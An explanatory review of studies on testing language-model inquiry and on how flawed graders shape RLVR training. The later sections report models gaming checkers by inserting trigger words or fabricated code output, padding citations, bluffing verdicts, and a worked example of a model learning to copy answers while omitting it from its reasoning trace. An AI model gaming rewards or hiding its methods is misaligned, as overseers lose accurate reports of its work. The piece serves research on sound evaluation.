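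However, a model can check its answer without changing it. If the answer is already right in 95 of 100 traces when the model writes "wait", a perfect check would change only five answers. A low rate of changed answers is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't really checking. A more informative test would plant an error before the "wait" in half the traces and leave the other half intact. A model that really checks would correct the planted errors and keep the sound work, while one that doesn't would continue in much the same way in both halves.

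## Testing inquiry over many rounds of evidence

In tests such as SIEV, a model reconsiders an answer without learning anything new. In most investigations, the solver also has to decide what to find out next. Suppose a greenhouse's tomato yield has dropped. An investigator might suspect the fertilizer, the lighting or a blocked pipe, test one, and use the result to decide whether to test again or stop. A correct diagnosis could come from careful investigation, a lucky first guess or general knowledge of greenhouses, so evaluators also look at which tests the model ran and how it used the results.

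### A research paper as a game

*InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) turned 30 published neuroscience papers into games of this kind. GPT-5-Pro, an OpenAI model, divided each paper into a topic, subtopics, studies and results. It also drew up a dependency graph showing which subtopics an agent must explore before others make sense. For example, an agent might have to establish that a brain signal exists before studying its cause. Two models then checked the material, and people reviewed the problems the models flagged.

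The game works like this:

1. The agent reads the topic and proposes a subtopic in its own words.
2. A program compares the proposal with the paper's subtopics, using numerical representations of their meaning. If the closest match is similar enough and the agent has explored its prerequisites, the agent moves on. Otherwise it gets a hint and tries again. The fourth hint gives the subtopic away.
3. The agent designs a study. The program matches the design in the same way, then substitutes the study that the paper's authors actually ran.
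4. The agent reads the result and chooses to repeat the study, explore another subtopic or draw a conclusion. In some runs, a set share of the results are plausible fakes that contradict the paper.
5. When the agent chooses to conclude, or reaches the turn limit, it writes a numbered list of findings.

Cui computes two scores. Coverage is the share of the paper's subtopics that the agent visited:

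coverage = subtopics visited / all subtopics

The conclusion score compares the agent's list with the paper's own conclusions. For each conclusion i, a model judge gives a mark Sᵢ of 1 if the agent recovered it, 0.6 if it did so partly and 0 otherwise. The program multiplies this by pᵢ, the share of the results supporting that conclusion that the agent saw in their true form:

Q = Σ pᵢSᵢ

Suppose a paper has four conclusions, each resting on two results.

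| Conclusion | Results seen | p | S | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The credits add up to 1.80. The published scores are all below 0.3, so they are probably averages, which would make this score 0.45. Without the evidence weights, the average would be 0.90. The weights stop an agent from earning credit for a conclusion it remembered or guessed, such as the fourth one here.

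| Model | Coverage | Conclusion score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 0.353 | 0.295 |
| o3 | 0.337 | 0.279 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.324 | 0.272 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.292 | 0.218 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.268 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.262 | 0.164 |

These models date from 2025. An agent gets no credit for results it never saw, so a low conclusion score may reflect early stopping more than faulty interpretation. Each model's conclusion score was between 63% and 87% of its coverage, which fits this explanation.

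Cui takes the low coverage as a sign that models may lack depth and persistence, but agents may also stop early because they don't know how many subtopics the paper has and the instructions invite them to conclude once they have enough evidence. Coverage also doesn't measure insight very well, because a subtopic counts in full even if the agent needed all four hints to find it. If an agent has a good idea that the researchers didn't pursue, it gets a rejection and a hint towards what they did. The game therefore tests how closely an agent retraces one successful investigation, although other routes might have worked as well.

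### Fake results and the claim that judgment erodes

Cui counts a fake result as spotted only if the agent repeats the study immediately afterwards. As a control, Cui showed models the fake results in isolation and asked whether each was scientifically valid. Many models were right about half the time, which is chance level for a yes-or-no question. In the game, the share of fakes spotted sometimes fell below half. Cui concludes that models' critical judgment weakens over long interactions because they concentrate on making progress and keeping their account coherent.

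The two percentages aren't directly comparable. In the control, the model only has to say yes or no. In the game, repeating the study is one of three moves. An agent with doubts might instead investigate a related subtopic or leave the result out of its conclusions, and neither would count as spotting the fake.

False alarms, where an agent repeats a study that gave a real result, also matter. Suppose an agent repeats the study after 30 of 100 fake results and 1 of 100 real ones. Its 30% is below chance level, but it still tells fake results from real ones better than an agent that tosses a coin, which would repeat the study after about 50 of each. Cui reports that the agents rarely repeated studies with real results, so they may have been reluctant to repeat a study rather than worse at judging it. A fairer test would use the same yes-or-no question in both settings, with real and fake results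 mixed together.

Cui also found that every model except DeepSeek R1 did worse on papers published after its training data ended. Remembering a paper could help an agent propose the same subtopics, even though the evidence weights limit the credit for remembered conclusions. However, the earlier and later papers may also differ in difficulty, and there were only 30 in total. *SciGame* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison by pairing familiar scientific laws with counterfactual versions, to test whether an agent follows evidence that conflicts with what it already knows.

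### Judging evidence and acting on the judgment

An agent can recognize bad evidence and still carry on as before. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recorded agents' judgments and actions separately. Each agent had up to eight actions to answer a question, using a tool that searched ten paragraphs. In some runs the tool failed and returned paragraphs about something else. The researchers asked for a one-word verdict on each result, "useful" or "useless", in a copy of the conversation. The agent never saw that copy again, so the question couldn't influence its next action.

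The seven agents judged a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers made it answer at that point, it got 114 right.

An agent that does stop may be responding to the number of steps rather than to the evidence. To check, the researchers compared the chance of answering at the same step after two kinds of history:

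Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was judged useless) − P(answer, if the latest was judged useless but an earlier one useful)

If an agent answers 30% of the time after the all-useless history and 10% after the mixed one, Δ is +0.20. An agent that always stops at a fixed step has a Δ of zero. The four open models tested without help scored between −0.11 and −0.02, meaning they answered less often after the all-useless history. This may be partly sensible, since an agent that has already found something useful has more reason to answer. But when Zhang, Wan and colleagues statistically separated the effect of useful results from that of useless ones, each additional useless result still made the three smaller models slightly less likely to stop.

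The original prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, so continuing to search could have been reasonable. When the prompt included both facts, the smaller models answered, but mostly on their last action. Doubling the limit moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth without improving accuracy. Telling the models to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly, at best. When the software enforced that rule, success rates rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5, averaged over working and failing tools.

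Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose unaided decisions about when to stop partly followed the evidence. But it still used its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

Most of the benefit of stopping early comes from questions that the model can answer from memory. A user who wants an answer backed by a source might prefer the agent to keep looking or to report that the search failed. The five-result rule also suits this particular test, because tools that recover do so after at most three failures.

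These results suggest that some fakes in InquiTree may also have gone unspotted because agents doubted them but did not act on the doubt. However, a plausible false finding is much harder to recognize than an unrelated paragraph, so the InquiTree agents may have noticed less as well.

### When an earlier observation was wrong

An investigator sometimes learns that an earlier observation was wrong. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation with 474 games, each at five levels of difficulty. In each game, a program hides an object, such as a number, sequence or network, and answers the model's queries about it. The program also checks the final answer, so the score doesn't depend on a model judge.

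In one simple game, the hidden number is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the model can query a program about whether the number is odd or whether it is greater than 2. In the revision test, the program answers the second query falsely and corrects the answer on the next turn. Suppose the number is 3. The program first answers that the number is odd, then that it is not greater than 2, which leaves only 1. After the correction, the model should keep the first answer, reverse the second and conclude that the number is 3.

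| Model | Success, ordinary game | Success, with a corrected observation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.2% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 45.5% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-max | 43.7% | 36.0% |

The test is meant to show whether a model changes only the conclusions that depended on the false observation, but the score records only whether the final answer is right. A model that discarded all its evidence and started again could still pass, and one that revised its beliefs correctly could fail later for another reason. In the four-number game, a model that trusts the first two answers might submit 1 immediately and fail before it sees the correction. This is probably uncommon, since successful ordinary games took these models about 7 to 14 turns on average. Asking the model to list its conclusions before and after the correction would test selective revision more directly.

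In another version, the model receives all the available observations and must say which ones it doesn't need. The program removes those, and the model tries again. Gemini 3.1 Pro discarded 83% of the evidence, and its success fell from 70.8% to 48.9%. Fan, Han and colleagues conclude that models are better at using evidence than at identifying which evidence is necessary. Overlapping evidence may explain some of the fall. Suppose the answer is a whole number from 1 to 4, and the observations are "odd", "greater than 2" and "equal to 3". The last makes the other two unnecessary, and the first two together make the last unnecessary. A model that considered each observation separately could reasonably mark all three for removal.

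### Choosing the next experiment

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues at EPFL, 2026) tests whether models choose informative experiments. The test uses 174 hidden equations with three to five variables. For each one, the model sets the variables, sees the output and tries to work out the equation.

Suppose the hidden equation is D = A + B/C, and the model starts with A = 2, B = 6 and C = 3, which gives D = 4. Raising A to 3 gives 5, so the increase of 1 must come from A. Doubling B to 12 while keeping A at 2 gives 6. If the model makes both changes at once, D becomes 7, and the result doesn't show how much of the increase of 3 came from each variable.

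Without guidance or worked examples, only 22% of the models' experiments changed one variable at a time. The researchers then added guidance of the kind teachers give students, instructing the model to change one variable at a time, analyse the effect and propose an equation at set points. A verifier then reported whether the equation was right, and the model could continue for up to three rounds. They also tested the verifier without the other guidance to measure its effect. The table shows the share of equations that each model found without worked examples.

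| Model | Unguided | Verifier only | Guidance and verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.6% | 13.2% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.2% | 10.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 6.3% | 8.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 4.0% | 4.6% | 9.8% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% | 1.1% | 6.3% |

The verifier alone can account for GPT-4o's whole gain but only a small part of the gains for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B. Extra data can't explain the improvement, because the guided models could run slightly fewer experiments (at most 16 instead of 19 for an equation with three variables).

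With guidance, the share of experiments that changed one variable rose to 92%, but this mostly shows that the models followed an instruction. Even when the researchers chose the experiments, changing one variable at a time, no model found more than 16.7% of the equations without being shown worked examples. The models evidently also had trouble turning observations into an equation. All seven models are old by current standards, and none could use outside tools. A current model that can write code would probably do much better.

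### Repairing a failing system

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, gave current models a harder problem. The output of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, has dropped. The agent has 15 experiments to find the cause among about 25 controls and recommend a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work is little help. (*Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) instead builds its tasks on measurements from published laboratory experiments.)

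A program simulates the recommended fix and compares its effect with that of the best fix it could find. If U is the system's true performance, the benefit is

B = (U with the agent's fix − U with no change) / (U with the best fix − U with no change)

with negative values counted as zero. The fix passes if B is at least 0.9. If performance is 60 now and the best fix would raise it to 80, a fix that raises it to 77 has a benefit of 17/20, or 0.85, and fails. Full acceptance also requires a largely correct account of the cause. Unlike InquiTree, this scoring gives credit to any route that leads to a working fix, and it needs no model judge.

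Over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra averaged 43% acceptance, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. The program can evaluate every experiment, so it can also show how far each investigation got. The table gives the share of first-run investigations that reached each stage. A "true control" is a control that acts on the cause.

| Stage | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
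| Tested a true control by itself | 94% | 59% | 57% |
| Also tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 44% | 54% |
| Ran a working fix | 50% | 39% | 6% |
| Recommended a working fix | 50% | 39% | 2% |
| Also explained the cause | 41% | 17% | 2% |

Astra usually found a relevant control but often missed the right dose or a second control that the fix required. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best models in a companion test whose questions specified the causal comparison or decision, so its main difficulty here was probably working out what to test.

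No model fixed more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes. In those systems, changing one control at a time can reveal each cause, but the repair has to combine two changes. A careful investigator would need to change two variables at once to test the full repair, but that experiment would count as non-strategic in the EPFL study. Grading an agent by whether it follows a recommended method can therefore penalize good experiments, as can grading it by whether it follows a paper's path.

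A simple program that ranked controls by their correlation with the output and then tested them fixed 51% of the systems, almost as many as Astra's 53%. A good success rate therefore doesn't require sophisticated inquiry. But the program was poor at explaining the cause. It also kept all its data in memory, while the agents saw only the latest result and their own notes. When Astra could see the full history, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, so poor record-keeping probably caused some of its failures.

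Scores also varied widely between runs. GPT-6.1 Sol's acceptance was 43%, 22% and 31% in three runs on the same 54 systems. Comparing models reliably therefore requires repeated runs, which are expensive when each run consists of dozens of long investigations.

### Unpublished research questions

No program can simulate the right answer to an open research question. For *EurekaBench* (2026), researchers worked with specialists to write grading criteria for scientific problems that are only partly solved. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had the papers' original authors grade the answers. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when the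 data given to a model for tables has shifted.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits, additional computing credits and full web access. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents' first ideas resembled the authors' own early approaches, so the agents are unlikely to have received low grades for taking an unfamiliar route. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents discarded promising hypotheses after small, weak tests and settled for less ambitious ones. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting shifts, failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model would help. Viet Nguyen, one of the authors who graded the work, called that conclusion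 "a huge leap".

A copy of the model also reviewed the work over fifteen rounds, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half of their model credits unused. As in the study of failing search tools, they largely carried on despite having an accurate negative judgment. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and offered no way to report that the project had failed.

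The AI reviews are weaker evidence of how accurate AI reviewers are, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that recommendation in their final reports. An evaluation that relied on that tool could have reached the opposite conclusion from the experts.

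The expert grades also have weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. In a second test on the data-shift question, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when run in OpenAI's own agent software, although it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Newer models might do better.

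Before the results were known, twelve collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that had been the true chance for each paper, there would still have been a 49% chance that both were rejected. The two grades are therefore weak evidence of how often such agents would succeed. The logs and written reviews are more useful because they show where the work went wrong. Estimating a success rate would take many more papers, each requiring an unpublished study, days of an expert's time and thousands of dollars in computing.

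## What happens to each grader when models are trained against it

Developers also use graders to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts each problem several times, an automatic check assigns each attempt a reward, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares each attempt's reward with the average for that set of attempts. If they all earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

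An accuracy test measures how a grader handles what models currently write, but training changes what they write. A wrong answer that the grader accepts gets the same reward as a right one, so a model that finds a reliable way to produce such answers will tend to produce more of them.

### How a rare error becomes common

Suppose a model works carefully on 99% of its attempts and takes a shortcut on the other 1%, such as writing its answer in a form that the checker misreads. Careful attempts are right 60% of the time, and the checker grades them all correctly. The shortcut is right 5% of the time but passes 95% of the time. After each round, the developer retrains the model to imitate the attempts that passed. The ratio of shortcuts to careful attempts grows by a factor of about 1.58 (0.95/0.60) each round.

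| Round | Attempts using the shortcut | Reported score | Attempts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 9% | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 50% | 78% | 32% |
| 15 | 91% | 92% | 10% |
| 20 | 99% | 95% | 6% |

The checker itself never changes. Its verdict is right on 99.1% of the first round's attempts and on about 11% of the last round's.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a general condition for this. Let p be the share of attempts that pass and q the share of passes that are wrong, so that p(1 − q) of all attempts are right. Accuracy falls while the reported score rises if

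p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

In the example, p rises from 0.60 to 0.78 over the first ten rounds, but q rises from 1.5% to 58%.

They also prove that if the checker's verdicts are the only information about correctness, the training record looks the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so the record alone can't reveal the problem. The proof doesn't apply to a reader who can work out the answers independently. Moya and colleagues show that auditing some of the accepted answers can provide enough information to reduce accepted errors and increase right answers, provided the correction outweighs the reward for errors.

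### Lucky derivations earn the full reward

When the reward depends only on the final answer, flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer gets the same reward as sound reasoning. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a model to judge the reasoning behind right answers from three models, and found flaws in 20% to 40% of cases. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model with RLVR. Its accuracy rose steadily, but about 30% of its right answers still had flawed reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that on some hard problems, the reasoning behind right answers remained poor throughout training.

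Ding and colleagues' remedy gives a sound solution a reward of 1, a wrong answer −1, and a right answer with flawed reasoning 0. Because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with its group's average, the effect of a 0 changes as the model improves. If a group has one sound solution, two flawed ones and five wrong answers, the average is −0.5, so training makes the flawed solutions more likely. If it has five sound solutions, two flawed ones and one wrong answer, the average is 0.5, so training makes the flawed solutions less likely.

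The researchers chose this because they found that flawed solutions help a weak model make early progress but hold it back later. They report higher accuracy on competition maths and science questions, and fewer flawed solutions. But the method needs a second grader to read the reasoning, and many of the models they considered for that role were too critical, flagging things like unsimplified fractions.

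### Random errors and errors that a model can trigger

Studies disagree about how accurate the checker needs to be. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python tasks and reversed every verdict in randomly chosen groups. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's final score was within one percentage point of its score with no verdicts reversed, and with 30% it was about two points lower. Reversed groups train the model in the wrong direction and cancel part of the signal from the others. When 20% are reversed, they cancel 20 points of the remaining 80%, which leaves 60% of the useful signal on average.

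The evidence for a general tolerance of noise is weak. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Reversing the grades of individual attempts instead of whole groups lowered the score by roughly 4 points, even at a 10% rate. The noise was also redrawn each time, so no particular wrong answer could reliably earn a reward.

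In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how models learn when the checker's errors follow a pattern. They trained models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With an error-free checker, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%. The researchers then gave the checker one flaw at a time.

| Flaw in the checker | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
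| Rejects right answers written in English | A longer delay, then improvement |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Accuracy collapses |

When the checker rejected English, one model learned to answer in Chinese. In the "Certainly" runs, the model mostly added the word and kept solving the sums properly. In the "python" runs, it wrote imitation code and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with a clean checker.

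The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the researchers made the checker accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it accepted fewer wrong answers than before, but training went worse. The one-sided error probably taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Model judges have similar weaknesses even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to approve responses containing phrases that typically open a solution. After a model was trained against this judge, about 94% of the model's outputs were "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs against a judge collapsed, mostly into empty responses.

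However, training against a real checker with lasting flaws sometimes does little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models against either a task's original tests, about three per task, or a larger set of about 105. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, and nearly half of their apparent false passes were in fact wrong programs. Yet after 400 steps, the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks. False passes did not become more common during training, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes.

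Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest in *Wrong the Same Way* that the outcome depends on how many problems accept the same wrong answer. They trained a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems made the model less likely to give it. When the checker accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average.

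The ten runs behind that average ended between 2% and 56%, and their median was below the starting level, so a widely accepted error doesn't always spread. The hypothesis does fit the larger studies. Writing "python" works on every sum, while a wrong program that passes one task's tests will usually fail another's.

Random grading errors can also harm training, though results differ between models and studies. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a Qwen model still learned well with 40% of its rewards reversed, but a Llama model collapsed at 30%. They also cite evidence that random false passes do more harm than random false fails when training models to write code. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, cite a study of grade-school maths that found the opposite. The clearest danger is still a systematic error, a false pass that the model can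 trigger on many problems.

### Rewarding the reasons

Rewarding steps could stop flawed derivations that happen to reach the right answer from earning full reward, but models can also learn to exploit trained PRMs. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a very small model rewarded only for its reasoning wrote plausible steps that often contradicted each other. The same model made derivation and arithmetic errors when rewarded only for its answers.

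Without a perfect step grader for comparison, it is hard to measure how far an imperfect one misleads a model. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using access-control policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an action. Each case has ten features, such as the user's role and the target domain. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features determine each decision. The model had to state the decision and cite the features that determined it.

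Suppose two features settle a case. A model that cites only those two has perfect precision and recall, and earns a reward of 1. If it adds six irrelevant features, its precision falls to 2/8 while its recall stays at 1, so its reward is

2 × 0.25 × 1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.4

(The full reward also penalizes wrong decisions and excessive length.)

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against this exact reward and against seven kinds of degraded grader. The exact grader scored every attempt, whichever grader was used for training. The model scored 0.731 before training, and the table shows its score from the exact grader afterwards on policies it had not trained on. Where there are two scores, they come from separate runs.

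| Training grader | What was wrong with it | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignored the cited features | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the case | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignored irrelevant citations | 0.692 |
| Noisy | Misread whether the model had cited each feature, 5% or 30% of the time | 0.821 at 5%, 0.641 at 30% |
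| Coarse | Could not tell related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated | Was missing one of the policy's rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge | Used a language model to identify the citations | 0.865 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained against the sufficiency and recall graders, because neither penalized irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the grader's score reached 0.940 while the exact score fell to 0.667. The outcome-only grader failed because the model already made the right decisions. All its attempts therefore usually earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. It would learn more from an outcome reward on harder problems.

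The coarse and outdated graders often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mostly on ranking. The model judge also ranked them well. Before training, the researchers measured how often each grader preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, combined with a short trial to see how often all attempts earned the same reward, predicted what kind of failure would follow. For the same amount of ranking error reaching the model, graders that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low.

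The size of the damage did not replicate. In the original experiment, the model trained against the sufficiency grader scored 0.218 lower on average than the one trained against the exact grader. In ten comparisons using different software, the gap ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, and the researchers could not explain the difference. They tested the model judge in only one run, so its good result is tentative. The exact score measures whether the cited features settle the case, but a model could cite the right features without having used them.

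### When refutation pays less than bluffing

Rewarding a model for questioning a claim is difficult when only one of the possible verdicts can be checked. In Bottman and Oblomkov's *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model has to say whether a program is correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, and a checker can confirm the failure. Tests can't prove that a program is correct, so the model always gets the reward for answering "correct", even when the program is buggy.

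Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for a valid counterexample and p the chance that the model's counterexample works. On a buggy program, an attempted refutation earns pr on average and a bluff earns b, so training should favour refutation when

pr/b > 1

One of the coding models started with p = 0.735. If b is 1 and r is 1.2, an attempt gets an average reward of 0.88, so the model does better by bluffing, which gets 1. Raising r to 2 increases the average reward for an attempt to 1.47, which makes attempting the better choice.

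The title refers to what can happen just below this threshold. Bluffing earns more reward at first, so the model attempts refutations less often, but training with the checker also makes it better at them. If p rises fast enough, refuting starts to earn more reward than bluffing before the model stops attempting refutations.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this mainly on logic puzzles, where the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs shifted towards bluffing and then recovered, ending with honest verdicts on 68% to 85% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. In four control runs, a lottery rewarded refutations at the same initial average rate whether or not they were valid, and all four ended in bluffing.

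After training, the bluffing models' internal activity still differed between puzzles whose conclusion followed and puzzles whose conclusion didn't. A simple classifier fitted to the models' activity before training still ranked a puzzle of the first kind above one of the second 92% to 99% of the time. The models were small, and the researchers deliberately rewarded unproved claims, so these results don't show how often ordinary training teaches bluffing.

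Setting the reward for refutation too high can make models reject correct programs. With pr/b at 3, two coding models called about half of the correct programs buggy after 100 training steps, up from 20% and 26% before training. They also caught more of the real bugs, so a test with only buggy programs would have shown an improvement.

"I don't know" can become a safe answer in the same way. In a test on grade-school maths, a right answer scored 1, abstaining scored 0 and a wrong answer lost λ points. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering scored better on average than abstaining only if λ was below 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. With λ at about 9, the model almost stopped answering, even on problems it could solve. With λ at about 3, it kept answering, probably because its accuracy improved during training.

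A model might also learn to express doubt without checking its work. If a grader rewards phrases such as "wait, let me check", the model can earn the reward by writing the phrase, which is much easier than finding an error. The "Certainly" runs show that a model can learn to add a rewarded word and otherwise carry on as before. Those runs did not reward doubt, so they show only that the same could happen with expressions of doubt.

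A safer training setup would reward a doubt only when the model identifies a real flaw, and would include sound problems on which a false objection lowers the model's reward. When Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded verdicts on the logic puzzles only if they came with valid proofs, the models gave honest verdicts at least 90% of the time. This works only when a checker can verify a proof of either verdict, and their program checker could not verify proofs of the verdict "correct".

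### Whether graders should see the trace

Developers who read traces to detect cheating have a reason to keep graders from seeing those traces during training. Suppose a model passes 50% of its tests when it works honestly and 90% when it copies from an answer file. If a grader gives 1 point for each passed test and subtracts 1 point whenever the trace mentions copying, the model averages 0.5 points for honest work, −0.1 for copying that it mentions, and 0.9 for copying that it doesn't mention. Training can therefore teach the model to keep copying and leave it out of the trace. If the trace never affects the reward, the model gains nothing by hiding what it did.

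Rewarding only answers leaves unsound reasoning uncorrected. Ding and colleagues found that the share of flawed solutions can stay almost unchanged. An ungraded trace may also become less informative. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. They measured how much its answers depended on the trace by cutting the trace short, and checked whether another model would reach the same answer from the trace with and without seeing the question. The first measure fell on 19 of the 40 kinds of puzzle and the second on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

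Adding rewards for these two measures improved both without reducing accuracy. But the second reward requires a grader to read the trace, so it could encourage the model to write traces that lead a reader to the answer but omit how the model found it.

One compromise is to ask for a proof as the final output and grade only the proof, not the trace before it. This penalizes unsound arguments in the proof without directly rewarding a clean-looking trace, although habits learned from writing proofs may carry over to the trace. Developers can also read traces without using them to calculate rewards. But if they keep discarding models whose traces look bad, they still select for traces that look good.
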